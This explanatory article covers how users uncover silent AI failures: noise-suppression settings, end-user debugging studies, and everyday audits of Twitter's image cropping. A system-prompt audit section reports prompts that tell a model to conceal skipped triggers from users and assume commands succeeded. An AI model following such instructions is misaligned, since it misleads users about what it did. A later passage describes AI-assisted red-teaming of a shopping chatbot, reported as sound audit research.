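The switch may not do what its label suggests. A Teams user complained in February 2022, under *How Noise Suppression Works in Teams Meetings* (Redmond, 2020), that quiet speech was cutting out and that turning noise suppression off had no effect. An iPhone owner reported in *FaceTime Wide Spectrum enabled but still filters background noise* (2026) that they had selected the microphone mode meant to let in surrounding sounds and the screen showed it was on, but the people at the other end still heard hardly any.

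In Zoom, choosing original sound in the settings only added a button to the meeting window, according to a user in *"Zoom optimized audio" overwrites both "Original sound for musicians" and "Live performance audio"* (2023). People then had to press that button in every meeting. Another user in the thread found that music still dropped out after a change from "Auto" to original sound, but not after a change from "Low". Anyone who tried the settings one after another would therefore have been testing the effect of their order too.

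A second filter can hide the effect of turning off the first. Suppose the meeting program and the computer's audio driver each reduce a voice to a tenth of its strength. Together they reduce it to a hundredth, a drop of 40 decibels. Turning off either one still leaves the voice 20 decibels too quiet, so a user who tests them one at a time may wrongly conclude that neither is at fault. A more reliable test is to turn off every filter at once, check that the voice returns, and then turn them back on one by one.

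This probably happened to some of the Teams users. One had found that "off" did nothing, but listeners stopped complaining after the user disabled "audio enhancements" in the Windows microphone settings. On Windows 11, disabling the enhancements was not always enough. It had not helped the choir recorder, and another user in the same thread eventually found the responsible setting in a separate program from Realtek, the audio chip maker. In *Background music in media is filtered out during video call* (2024), a forum adviser listed more noise-reduction programs from Dell, Acer, Asus and Lenovo, and said that "nobody can find them".

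Comparing the sound at two points can help locate a filter that can't be switched off. A Mac user in *Can't Disable Noise Suppression on MacOS* saw background sounds register on the computer's input meter but not on Zoom's. The sounds also came through when the user ran Zoom in a web browser. These results suggest that the Zoom app was filtering the sound, but macOS has its own voice filter for calls, which might act after the sound passes the macOS meter.

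Software can also process test calls and recordings differently from real calls. The Teams user whose voice kept cutting out in meetings had no trouble with a Windows recording or a Teams test call. On Android, each audio source can have its own filter. In an example from the Android Open Source Project, the filter for video targets wind rather than steady noise. On Windows, a call can use a different processing mode from a recording, according to Microsoft's *Audio Signal Processing Modes*. The most realistic test is another real call, with a second phone recording the audio that arrives.

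Intermittent faults can make an ineffective change look like a cure. The person who asked about missing background music found that disabling audio enhancements worked only the first time. In *Zoom Audio major issue with Original sound for musicians* (2025), someone who streamed funerals reported that the hymns disappeared at unpredictable moments, with nothing on the screen to show it. Later that day, the user and a colleague could not reproduce the problem and wondered whether Zoom filtered more heavily at busy times. Within a week, the user could reproduce it easily on three capture devices.

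Updates can change the product during a test. *Noise suppression is too aggressive even on low or Original sound* (2025) describes a user who taught breathing techniques and could transmit the sound of a breath with Zoom's suppression on "Low". After several updates, the same setting removed the sound. Results from before and after the updates were not comparable, even though the setting's label had not changed. In a test that lasts several weeks, it helps to record the version number with each result and occasionally return to the original setting to check that the failure still occurs.

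One Fairphone owner had a fault that seemed to arrive with the Android 14 update. The owner checked right after installing the latest update and found the fault still there, so when it later disappeared during an ordinary call, the owner didn't credit that update.

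## Tools that help users find and correct a model's mistakes

The families in the Fairphone thread were testing phones that gave them no recording of what the other person heard, no hint about which calls to suspect and no way to tell the noise filter that a child's voice was speech. Researchers have built tools that provide this kind of help for other software, mostly programs that sort messages. They call the work end-user debugging because the people who find and correct the mistakes are not programmers.

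The main experiments, published between 2010 and 2015, used simple classifiers, which are programs that assign each message to a category. Some of the messages dated from 1994. None of the experiments involved sound or a neural network, so they are better evidence of how people look for mistakes than of how well such tools would work on a phone.

### Only the user knows

A spam filter learns from one person's mail, and that person may want a newsletter that everyone else considers junk. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Explanatory Debugging* that users could tell a spam filter it had made a mistake but could not explain why it was wrong. The engineers who wrote the learning program couldn't help either, because they never saw individual users' versions of the filter.

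Groce, Kulesza and colleagues (2014) point out in *You Are the Only Possible Oracle* that the only person who can say whether an output is right is often a user with no training in testing. They define a test as the user's verdict on an output, and a failure as an output the user marks wrong, so a mistake that nobody checks doesn't count as a failure.

This starting point fits some default-on features better than others. For example, only the people on a call can say whether they want to hear the violin. By contrast, although the parent was the one in the room, anyone with the original recording, including Google's engineers, could tell that a child was speaking.

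### Choosing what to check

*Where Are My Intelligent Assistant's Mistakes?* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2011) describes WYSIWYT/ML ("What You See Is What You Test for Machine Learning"), which the researchers adapted from a method for finding errors in spreadsheets. Their prototype looked like an email program and sorted newsgroup posts by topic.

The prototype began by ranking the posts so that users could check the likeliest mistakes first. The team tried three rankings:

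| Ranking | Posts at the top of the list | Reason to suspect them |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Those whose chosen topic had a low probability | The classifier nearly chose another topic |
| Similarity | Those least like the training examples | The classifier had learned from nothing similar |
| Relevance | Those with few of the 20 most informative words | The classifier had little to go on |

The user then marked a topic as right or wrong, or as "maybe" right or wrong. The program copied that verdict to similar posts with the same predicted topic. It measured the similarity of two posts, a and b, by the words they shared:

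similarity(a, b) = Σ a(w) b(w) / (√Σ a(w)² × √Σ b(w)²)

Here a(w) is the weight of word w in post a, and the sums run over all words. The similarity is 0 for posts with no words in common and 1 for posts with the same words in the same proportions. The program copied a verdict whenever the similarity exceeded 0.05. This is a low threshold, because if every word has equal weight, two posts that each contain 20 different words score 0.10 when they share only two.

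Next, the program displayed coverage, the share of posts that had a verdict from the user or the copying step. In an example from Groce and colleagues, nine of ten outputs are very similar and have the same label. Checking one of the nine gives 90% coverage, while checking only the tenth gives 10%.

Finally, the program continued to monitor the classifier after the user had checked it. If new posts arrived that were unlike the ones already checked, or the classifier began labelling old ones differently, coverage fell and the user knew to check again. This would have helped the breathing teacher whose Zoom setting stopped working after an update. The 2011 experiment didn't test this step, as it covered only a user's first assessment of a classifier.

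### Ten minutes with 200 posts

The experiment had 48 participants, none of them computer science students. The posts were about cars, motorcycles, computers or religion, and the classifier labeled 85% of them correctly, leaving 30 mistakes in each set of 200. Every participant spent ten minutes with each of four versions of the program, one for each ranking and one with no ranking or copied verdicts. The last column of the table covers one difficult post, described below.

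| Version | Mistakes found, out of 30 | People who found the difficult post |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 12.2 | 9 of 24 |
| Similarity | 10.3 | 11 of 25 |
| Relevance | 10.0 | 19 of 23 |
| No help | 6.5 | Not given |

All three rankings helped, and the best nearly doubled the number of mistakes found. Because the same people used every version, differences in skill between participants can't explain the gain. But even with the best ranking, people found only about 12 of the 30 mistakes in ten minutes.

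The copied verdicts are less impressive. Participants made about 55 checks per session, and copying raised the number of posts with a verdict to 117. Of the copied "right" marks, 92% were correct, but about 85% would have been correct if the program had placed them at random, because most of the topics were already right. Only 19% of the copied "wrong" marks were correct, compared with roughly 15% for random ones. Kulesza and colleagues say users could safely skip the posts with a copied "right" mark. That would save time, but with about 55 such marks per session, users would also miss about four mistakes.

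### Confident mistakes

The difficult post had the subject line "Mission Aviation Fellowship", and its writer asked whether anyone knew about the group. It belonged under religion, but the classifier put it under computers with high probability, so the confidence ranking placed it far down the list. On a priority scale from 0 to 1, the post scored 0.14 for confidence and 0.58 for similarity. It scored 1.00 for relevance because it contained none of the informative words. Most people who used the relevance ranking found the post, and most of the others did not.

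A confidence ranking sorts outputs by the classifier's own estimate of how likely they are to be right, so it necessarily puts mistakes with high estimates near the bottom. Groce and colleagues call these mistakes "surprise failures". A fluent but wrong caption can also be a surprise failure if the recogniser gave the wrong word a high score.

Groce and colleagues ran large computer simulations because one post can't show which ranking is best for finding confident mistakes in general. They used three collections of news stories, emails and newsgroup posts, and two kinds of classifier. The known correct labels were used in place of a user. In each simulation, they selected 5 to 25 outputs and counted how many were wrong.

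Low confidence was the best guide to ordinary mistakes in five of the six combinations. One classifier mislabeled 3.5% of Reuters news stories, or about 1 in 25 picked at random. It mislabeled 63% of the stories picked for its low confidence, or about 16 in 25.

The order changed for confident mistakes, because ranking outputs by confidence became useless as the classifier's confidence rose. Picking the outputs least like the training examples beat random selection in three of the six combinations. Random selection is slow, but it finds confident mistakes about as often as they occur. Someone who can check 20 outputs would do well to pick some with low confidence, some that are unusual and a few at random. Groce and colleagues suggested combining their rankings but had not yet tried it.

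They also simulated what a user might do without guidance, such as checking a typical example of each category. This usually did no better than random selection and was sometimes worse, because even poor classifiers get typical cases right. An adult who tests a call by saying "can you hear me?" in a normal voice is checking a typical case.

### Where people got stuck

Finding a mistake is easier than knowing what to change. For *Why-Oriented End-User Debugging of Naive Bayes Text Classification* (2011), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues built an email program that answered questions such as why a message would go into a particular folder. It answered with a row of bars showing how strongly each word counted for or against the folder. Users could drag a bar up or down, and the program immediately updated its predictions for the whole inbox.

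In the study, 22 students without a computer science background used the tool for 40 minutes, working in pairs so that they would talk about what they were doing. Each pair ran into an average of 29 barriers, points at which they didn't know how to proceed or what had just happened. That was nearly twice the number of messages they filed.

Choosing what to change accounted for 40% of the barriers. The messages contained about 6,000 different words, and one pair considered "working", "scheduling" and "scientist" and found an objection to each. Another 28% of the barriers concerned how a change had affected the program's other predictions. People had much less trouble with the bars themselves. Barriers were as common after 40 minutes of practice as at the beginning of the session.

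Of the participants' requests for information, 42% were for concrete advice about which word to change, by how much, and what would happen if they did. The study had no comparison group and was meant to find obstacles, so it can't show whether the program was better than an ordinary one. It does suggest that adding settings to a noise suppressor would not help much without advice on which one to try.

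### Explaining the correction

In the 2010 work, Kulesza and colleagues had already found that explanations could change people's folk theories. They asked nine students how a program categorised parts of transcripts from a study of spreadsheet errors. Almost all thought it looked for single keywords. After reading short explanations, seven mentioned relationships between neighbouring passages, and five understood that probabilities were involved. But they tended to treat the probabilities as fixed rules.

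*Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out design principles for explanations that users can correct. A program should explain accurately how it works and leave out nothing important, without overwhelming the user. Users should be able to make corrections in the explanation itself and undo them. Every correction should have an effect, and users should see even small effects.

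Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages about hockey and baseball with a method called naive Bayes. For each folder c, the program multiplies the share of messages already in the folder by the probability of each word in the new message:

score(c) = P(c) × Π P(w | c)^f(w)

Here f(w) is the number of times word w appears in the message. The folder with the higher score wins. The program estimates each word's probability from its training messages:

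P(w | c) = (p(w, c) + F(w, c)) / (Σp + ΣF)

F(w, c) is the number of times word w appeared in folder c, and p(w, c) is an extra count, normally 1, that prevents a probability of zero. The sums cover all the words the program uses for that folder. EluciDebug let users change p by dragging a bar, which in effect adds extra appearances of the word to the folder's count.

Suppose the program uses ten words, which appear 90 times in total in each folder. "Playoff" appears three times under hockey and once under baseball. Its probability is (1 + 3) / (10 + 90) = 4% for hockey and 2% for baseball, so each "playoff" in a new message doubles the odds of hockey. If the user drags the hockey bar to raise p from 1 to 6, the probability for hockey becomes (6 + 3) / (15 + 90), or about 8.6%, and each "playoff" multiplies the odds by about 4.3.

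In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible. The program started with five examples of each sport. Forty participants used EluciDebug, and 37 used a version without explanations, in which they could only move messages into the right folder. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 2PR / (P + R). For each category, P is the share of messages the program put there that belonged there, and R is the share of messages belonging there that the program put there.

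| Average result | EluciDebug | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| Final F1, using a short list of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Final F1, using every word | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| F1 gain per action, short list | 0.34 points | 0.16 points |
| F1 gain per action, every word | 0.97 points | 0.65 points |
| Understanding of the program, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

Each correction in EluciDebug, which explains its predictions, improved the classifier up to twice as much as a correction in a version where people could only label messages. This matters most when a user has few examples or little time. But people using the label-only version labelled almost four times as many messages. With that many labels, their classifier was more accurate when the researchers later let it use every word.

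The understanding score was 52% higher with EluciDebug, but that figure probably overstates the program's benefit. During the test, the EluciDebug group had a sheet listing the program's important words, and the other group did not. About three quarters of the difference came from questions about less obvious words, which the sheet would have helped answer. Both groups did badly on questions about the effect of folder size, with averages of 1.8 and 0.6 out of 8.

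### What a default-on feature lacks

These prototypes gave users a list of outputs, a confidence score and a way to make corrections. A typical noise suppressor gives the caller none of these. The table lists possible substitutes, which are untested ideas for designers.

| What the message sorters had | What a caller usually has | A possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| A list of past outputs | Nothing, once the sound has gone | The last 30 seconds before and after filtering, stored on the phone |
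| A confidence score | None on the screen | A mark wherever the filter removed a lot of sound |
| A way to correct the program | At most a switch | A "keep this sound" button with an undo |
| A warning when behaviour changes | Release notes, sometimes | A saved test recording to replay after each update |

The recording before and after filtering would help most. A parent who could hear the child only in the unfiltered version would know within a minute that the filter was the cause, which the forum users spent weeks trying to find out. The recording would also include people nearby, so the phone should delete it quickly and not share it without permission. It would not reveal a fault in the network or the other person's phone, but if the filtered version sounded right, one of them would probably be the cause.

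A confidence score might not help much, even if the phone displayed one. If a noise suppressor gives a child's voice a mask value of 0.05, it has confidently misclassified the voice as noise, so a list of the filter's least certain moments would leave it out. Marking every heavily filtered moment would include the mistake, but also every passing lorry. The parent could easily dismiss these false alarms because they know when the child was talking.

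Corrections are harder to carry over. EluciDebug could explain its decisions with a list of words, but a neural network that filters sound has no such list, and under the 2015 principles an explanation should not describe a model as simpler than it is. A voice sample may not be enough either, since it prevented only about a quarter of the loss in Zolkepli's tests of voice isolators. Each message sorter belonged to one person, but millions of phones may run the same sound filter, so a correction stored on one phone doesn't help anyone else.

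Tools for finding and correcting mistakes are easier to add to text features. A captioning program can keep its transcript with the audio, and a phone that summarises alerts already has the full alerts.

### Newer tools for language models

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) presents a tool for blind people that does not rely on confidence scores. It has three AI models describe the same picture three times each, then combines the nine descriptions, either by listing agreements and disagreements or by writing something like "the chair is red, pink, or magenta". This automates the comparison some blind users already made by running a photograph through several apps.

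In a study of 15 blind and low-vision people, participants identified 4.9 times as many unreliable claims with the combined descriptions as with a single one, and 14 preferred seeing the variations. They also trusted the descriptions less overall, which is appropriate when claims are wrong but could lead people to doubt correct ones. The method can't catch a mistake that all the models make, so such a mistake can still look reliable. Even so, it is the most promising of these ideas for default-on features because it doesn't require access to a product's inner workings.

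Other tools give people more to inspect. *MUSE* (2026) shows an AI data-analysis agent's work as a series of steps, with logs that users can read and a chat window for corrections. Its 15 test participants came from varied fields, including botany and finance, but they all had an academic background and were doing data analysis. *CLEAR* (2025), which groups a language model's recurring errors, is for developers of models and applications.

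An explanation that users like does not necessarily help them correct mistakes. In *Beyond the Traceback* (2026), language models rewrote Python's error messages. People liked the new versions but did not reliably fix more bugs or fix them faster. That study concerned ordinary programming errors, which produce a message, whereas silent failures do not. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) names as its main open question whether users catch a "quietly wrong" database query written by a model, and proposes planting errors and counting how many people notice. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) used planted errors to compare four ways of presenting a model's solutions to school mathematics problems, with 125 students in the final analysis.

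### Checking the instructions

Many language-model products also have a system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer gives the model before the user types anything. Users can't test these instructions by looking at outputs alone. In *Who Controls the Conversation?*, Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) point out that developers can change the system prompt at any time without users seeing the change. In July 2025, xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok several times in a week. A user who got different answers on Monday and Friday might have blamed the model or their own wording.

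Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AISPA*, audited system prompts from 88 commercial products for instructions that protect users or work against them, in eight categories such as truthfulness, privacy and user control. A language model proposed passages, six trained annotators screened them, and three experts made the final decisions, labelling an instruction problematic only when all three agreed.

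Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but 34 also had a problematic one. Some of the problematic instructions could cause silent failures by design. One was to skip any trigger that made no sense and "DO NOT tell the user about it". Another was to assume that a command had worked if the expected output did not appear. The reason for such a failure is obvious to anyone who reads the prompt, but users could not find it by checking alone.

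The audit's prompts came from public collections of leaked or disclosed texts, and only 50 of the 88 had a match for the same product in a second collection. Some may be out of date, and products whose prompts leak easily may differ from the rest. The audit also covers only developers' instructions, which a model may not follow. Lin and colleagues want developers to submit their prompts to independent auditors before release. This would remove the reliance on leaked copies but wouldn't show whether models follow the prompts. The approach doesn't apply to noise suppressors, because their behaviour comes from training and settings rather than written instructions.

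### Will anyone bother?

One objection to all these tools is that most people won't use them. Groce and colleagues cite research suggesting that spreadsheet users will judge only a few outputs, perhaps fewer than ten. People who skip testing may also keep skipping it, because it saves them time and they take the few errors they happen to notice as proof that they are good at catching errors. Kulesza and colleagues admit that the 2011 experiment doesn't answer this objection. Its participants checked 55 posts in ten minutes because the researchers had asked them to.

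With the Reuters classifier, a user who checked stories at random would need about 29 checks to find each mistake, while a user who followed the confidence ranking would need fewer than two. That makes a limit of ten checks much less of a problem. However, the ranking would still miss mistakes the classifier made with high confidence, and real users gained less from the rankings than the simulations suggested.

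The objection is stronger for default-on features, because people who don't know a filter exists have no reason to test it. Expecting them to review their calls every week is unrealistic, and a product that asked them to would soon annoy them. Testing tools can't replace the developer's own checks on children's voices or unusual speech.

People who already suspect a fault are much more willing to check for it. Users borrowed phones, joined meetings from a second account and compared microphones without knowing whether any of it would help. One person ran up medical bills before blaming Zoom for a lisp, and could have played back 30 seconds of sound before and after filtering in a minute.

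## How users pool their evidence

A family that tests its calls carefully can show that noise suppression removes its own child's voice, but not that the feature fails more often for children than for adults. The child may have an unusual voice, or the phone may be faulty, and more calls with the same child and phone won't rule out either. Comparing the two groups requires more children and adults than most households have.

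Other families have different children, rooms and phones, so they can test factors that one family can't vary. They can also contradict a theory by reporting a case that doesn't fit it. Their reports are most useful when families who had no trouble also contribute, but those families have little reason to visit a support forum.

Some complaints need only one example. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) cites Google Photos, which labelled a programmer's Black friends as gorillas. One such label was enough to justify a change. However, when the researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name and saw advertisements about arrest records, she had to search for many other names to find out whether Black-sounding names attracted more of these advertisements.

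### Four stages of an everyday audit

An everyday audit is an investigation that users carry out during ordinary use. Shen and colleagues collected 15 cases, studied four in detail and described four stages. First, someone comes across a problem, usually by accident. Second, that person tells others. Third, they propose causes and test them. The last stage is a remedy, such as press coverage, a lawsuit or a change to the product. Sometimes users supply the remedy themselves. Some TikTok users believed the app was suppressing videos by LGBTQ+ people and people of colour, so they commented on those videos to boost them. Many audits skip stages or stop early.

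### Testing Twitter's crop

The best-documented everyday audit examined Twitter's automatic image cropping, which was on by default. From 2018, Twitter used a machine-learning model to crop the preview of any photograph too large for its space. The model was trained on records of people's eye movements and scored each part of a picture by how likely people were to look there first. Twitter centred the crop near the highest-scoring point. Users had no control over how their pictures were cropped.

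In September 2020 a researcher named Madland posted screenshots of a Zoom call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only Madland, who is white. He swapped the two sides of the picture and posted it again, but the preview still showed only him.

Other users began making test pictures. An engineer named Arcieri put the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end of a very tall image and Barack Obama at the other, with white space between them, then swapped them. Twitter's automatic crop showed McConnell both times. Within days people had shared the post over 76,000 times, according to PetaPixel's *Twitter’s Photo Cropping Algorithm Draws Heat for Possible Racial Bias* (2020).

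Somebody suggested that the model might be selecting McConnell for his red tie, so Arcieri swapped it with Obama's blue one. The crop still showed McConnell. Obama appeared only after Arcieri inverted the picture's colours, DW reports. Users then varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. A Twitter engineer joined in and said the crop didn't use facial recognition.

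Twitter was unusually well suited to pooling evidence. Users could test the preview by posting a picture, everyone who saw the post saw the result, and anyone could open the full picture to check what the preview had left out. Parents whose phones cut out a child's voice have nothing comparable to post.

Some users doubted the conclusion from the beginning. One pointed out that a single example couldn't establish a pattern. The researcher Vinay Prabhu ran a larger test with 92 pairs of standardised photographs, and Twitter chose the Black face in 52 of them, according to Gizmodo. A fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the test showed no clear preference. Gizmodo set the result aside because of the "sheer volume" of informal evidence on the other side, but a pair of faces shared by thousands of people is still only one example.

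In January 2021 three students in Bern, Hug, Hunziker and Scheuner, tried again with computer-generated faces. They report in *Twitter apparently fixed their picture cropping* that Twitter's crop showed the lighter face in 14 of 30 pairs and the darker face in another 14. In the other two, the result depended on the order of the faces. The students suggested that Twitter had fixed any earlier bias but said they needed more data. A sample of 30 pairs can reveal only a very large bias.

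### Twitter's own count

Twitter had tested the model for bias before launch. Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) describes 200 trials for each pair of groups, such as white and Black or male and female, and says that the company's analyses had shown no racial or gender bias. Twitter also promised to give people more control over their previews.

Two hundred trials were too few to find a modest bias. Suppose the model chooses white faces 54% of the time. The number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting this, at the usual level of statistical significance, is

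n ≈ ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.54 × 0.46)) / 0.04)² ≈ 1,220

With 200 pairs, the chance is only about 20%.

The company's second test was much larger. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, used photographs of celebrities labelled by race and gender. For each comparison they drew 10,000 random pairs, placed the two pictures side by side and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. With no preference, each group would win 50% of the time. Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) gives the main results:

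- White people beat Black people by 4 percentage points more than an even split (54% to 46%).
- Women beat men by 8 points (58% to 42%).
- White women beat Black women by 7 points, and white men beat Black men by 2.

Yee and colleagues put the margin of error at one percentage point either way, but that covers only chance in how the photographs were paired. The 10,000 pairs reused the same photographs, including just 213 of white women, so a different collection of celebrities could have shifted the results by more than a point.

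The cause remained uncertain. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately and then compared the scores, the preference for white men over Black men reversed, while the preference for women remained. The surroundings of a face therefore affected the result as well as the face itself. They suggest that the model favoured high contrast, since most of the celebrity photographs had dark backgrounds, but call this explanation speculative.

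### Where the users were right

The users were right that the crop favoured white faces, at least on Twitter's own photographs, and the company's earlier test had missed it. Twitter's average may even understate what they saw. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, tested the model on pictures with the same tall shape and white gap as the McConnell and Obama image, using 500 random pairs for each comparison. These are the shares of pairs in which the model chose the white person:

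| Pair | Twitter's test | Tall format |
|---|---|---|
| White man and Black man | 52% | 59% |
| White woman and Black woman | 57% | 82% |
| White woman and Black man | 64% | 90% |

The bias was not uniform even in this format, since Black women were chosen over white men by 256 to 244. The faces came from the same database as Prabhu's 92 pairs, whose results had leaned slightly the other way. Prabhu and colleagues found that a small change to the shape, lighting or background could transform the results. They warned that a company could exploit this to get whatever answer it wanted. A critic could also do this. Even for the original picture, Google's cropping software would have chosen Obama, while Apple's would have focused on McConnell's red tie.

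Many users mistook consistency for a strong preference. The model always picks the face with the highest score, so a face that scores 0.51 beats one that scores 0.50 in every repetition. McConnell's repeated wins therefore showed only that the software was consistent. To measure how strong its preference was, users would have needed to post many different pairs of faces, such as a hundred, instead of repeating the same one.

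Some users also thought the model favored men over women, but Twitter's test found that it favored women. Users also complained that it cropped women's pictures to their chests or legs. Yee and colleagues checked 100 pictures of each gender and found that the model cropped away from the head in at most three per group, usually because it had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. Prabhu and colleagues tested 336 full-length photographs of women at red-carpet events, with company logos behind them. Twitter's model produced the crops that users had complained about in 138 of them (41%).

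The two results are compatible. Both teams traced the bad crops largely to lettering, logos and accessories, which are common in red-carpet photographs. The users found a real failure but probably misidentified its cause. Neither study shows that women fared worse than men in similar pictures, because Prabhu and colleagues tested only women.

In March 2021 Twitter began testing previews that showed standard-shaped photographs in full, and in May it released them to everyone. By then the size of the racial gap mattered less to the decision. Yee and colleagues argue that even a perfectly balanced model would deny people control over how they appear, and Twitter concluded that cropping "is a decision best made by people". Through their posts, users got the feature removed without having to prove how biased it was.

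That summer the company gave outsiders the old model's code and offered $7,000 in prizes for finding harms. Tech Brew (2021) says the organisers billed the contest as the industry's first bounty for algorithmic bias. One entrant used beauty filters to show that the model favoured slimmer, younger and lighter-skinned faces, according to Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people*. Another found that it cropped out elderly and disabled people. With the code, entrants could run the model as often as they liked, whereas users in 2020 could test it only by posting pictures one at a time.

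### Twenty-three people look for harm

The Twitter case shows what an audit can achieve when thousands of people join. To study how individuals find problems, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) recruited 23 people aged 20 to 64 for *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, giving priority to marginalised groups.

Each participant first spent about an hour on a video call, searching Google Images and thinking aloud. The researchers asked them to search for pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding, having judged the results of all these searches to be biased. Participants usually spotted the expected problem and often added others. For example, the researchers had chosen weddings because the results were mostly Western and Christian, and several participants noticed that the pictures also left out disabled people.

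For the next 14 days, participants kept a diary of possible harms they found online, with a screenshot and an explanation for each. Twenty-two of them sent in 160 reports. They came across 74 of the problems in everyday use and found the other 86 by searching for them.

These numbers don't measure how often people notice such problems on their own, because the researchers told participants to look for harmful bias, trained them on examples, and paid them $5 a report, up to $30. Money was not the only motive, though, since at least 28 of the 160 reports came from participants who had already earned the $30 maximum.

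Some reports were stronger evidence than others. The researchers had encouraged participants to send in cases they were unsure about, and participants described a problem as both harmful and caused by an algorithm in only 77 of the 160 reports. Some participants searched for a term because they expected bias, found little evidence of it and still concluded they had been right.

In the last part of the study, groups of three to five examined selected reports and wrote one up together. Discussion helped them notice missing information. One group, looking at a complaint that YouTube kept recommending videos by male game developers, wanted to know the reporter's age, gender and previous searches, and whether personalised advertising was on. The report included none of this, and the group couldn't ask the reporter. Many complaints about phones have similar gaps, and a missing version number or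 microphone setting can make two reports impossible to compare.

The study is good evidence that people with different backgrounds notice different problems. It applies less to sound filters, because an image search shows dozens of results on one screen, where a participant can spot a lopsided pattern at a glance.

### Dividing the work

In the Twitter case, some people made test pictures, others proposed theories and many passed on what they had seen. Shen and colleagues found that all four audits they studied closely lacked a good way to track findings. They suggest that designers encourage someone to do this. A running list of every pair of faces, including those where Twitter's crop favored the Black person, would have made the McConnell and Obama picture less decisive.

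Li and colleagues (2023) examined how users divided the work in audits that nobody had organised. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) draws on that analysis and a later one to identify four roles: exploring, inspecting, deliberating and reporting. Users pass the work to one another, so someone who finds an odd result doesn't also have to explain it or write it up.

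Several tools try to organise this work. IndieLabel (Lam and colleagues, 2022) is for checking a program that rates the tone of text. According to Park and colleagues, a user labels a small set of examples, and the tool estimates how that person would label the rest. It uses collaborative filtering, the method film sites use to predict one viewer's ratings from those of similar viewers. A single user can then compare these estimates with the program's ratings across thousands of comments. The estimates are likely to be worst for people whose views resemble nobody else's, and the program may also serve these people worst.

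Mozilla's RegretsReporter, a browser extension, let volunteers flag YouTube videos they regretted watching. It collected scattered complaints in one place, but only from people who chose to install it.

WeAudit (2025) covers programs that generate images from text. Its users alternate between investigation (trying prompts and inspecting the images) and deliberation (discussing and verifying what they found). They can also see worked examples and other people's attempts. Park and colleagues write that users in a field study lasting several weeks found subtle failures that others had overlooked. Professionals who work on such programs said they could act on the users' reports.

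### Adding AI to the audit

In September 2026, Park and colleagues proposed adding AI helpers to WeAudit's approach. They built a system for testing a shopping assistant, a chatbot that recommends products. One helper suggests questions that might provoke a bad answer, such as which supplements could replace a medicine that someone's mother can't afford. The auditor chooses what to ask and reads the replies. A second helper marks possible failures and a third drafts a report, and the auditor can accept or change both. A fourth combines the finished reports for the company's staff.

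In the experiment, 71 people tried the system with and without the helpers. With help, their average success rate at provoking a failure rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of approaches. But the suggestions also influenced what people tried next and sometimes narrowed it. Auditors often accepted the second helper's verdicts and the third's drafts with few changes, which weakens the human check the design was supposed to preserve.

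The four helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Google's Gemini 2.5. Park and colleagues themselves warn that automated testers may share the blind spots of the models they test. Repeating the experiment with helpers that run on another company's model would be a useful check.

Unlike the Twitter threads, the system shows staff the failed attempts alongside the successful ones, so they can tell whether a problem appeared in three tries out of four or three out of 400. Four professionals who reviewed the results wanted to know what the auditors had covered and whether each failure could be reproduced after a repair. They also wanted evidence that the helpers worked.

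People in this experiment were trying to make the assistant fail, rather than running into a failure while shopping. But one of their techniques carries over well to uneven failures. An auditor sends two requests that differ only in some fact about the user, such as age, and compares the answers. The test suggested on the Fairphone forum works the same way, by playing one recording into a call at several pitches.

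### Do users find what experts miss?

Shen and colleagues argue that users can detect harms that formal audits miss, because they know their own lives and use products in ways testers don't anticipate. In one example, a team spent months removing racial and gender bias from image-captioning software. After release, users found that it labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. Twitter's first test of its crop also missed what users noticed.

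These cases show that it happens but not how often, because Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases through their own knowledge and by searching news and social media. That method picks up audits that attracted attention and misses problems that experts fixed before release or that nobody noticed. None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would give users and experts the same product with known faults and count how many each group found.

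"Users" is also a broad term here. In nine of the 15 cases, Shen and colleagues describe the person who started the audit, or built the tool for it, as a researcher, programmer, engineer or technology entrepreneur. Sweeney came across the problem in an ordinary search, but she knew how to turn it into a statistical study, which most parents on a support forum don't know how to do.

In the Twitter case, users noticed the crop, kept it in the news and came up with the tall format, in which the bias was large. It took researchers with the model's code and thousands of pictures to measure the bias and discover that it favoured women. The bounty's technically skilled entrants could then build on what users had reported.

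### Which complaints spread

The Twitter crop had drawn a complaint almost two years earlier. In January 2019 the news site VentureBeat posted a picture of two men and two women, and the preview cut off both women's heads. The article was about four AI researchers, one of whom, Rumman Chowdhury, later led the Twitter team that ran the bounty. Very few people joined in the complaint, and it had little effect.

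Shen and colleagues can't say why this complaint didn't spread while the one about race did. The two complaints came from people with similarly large followings. Public attention to racial justice in 2020 may have helped the complaint about race spread, and its test with two faces was easy for others to copy and vary.

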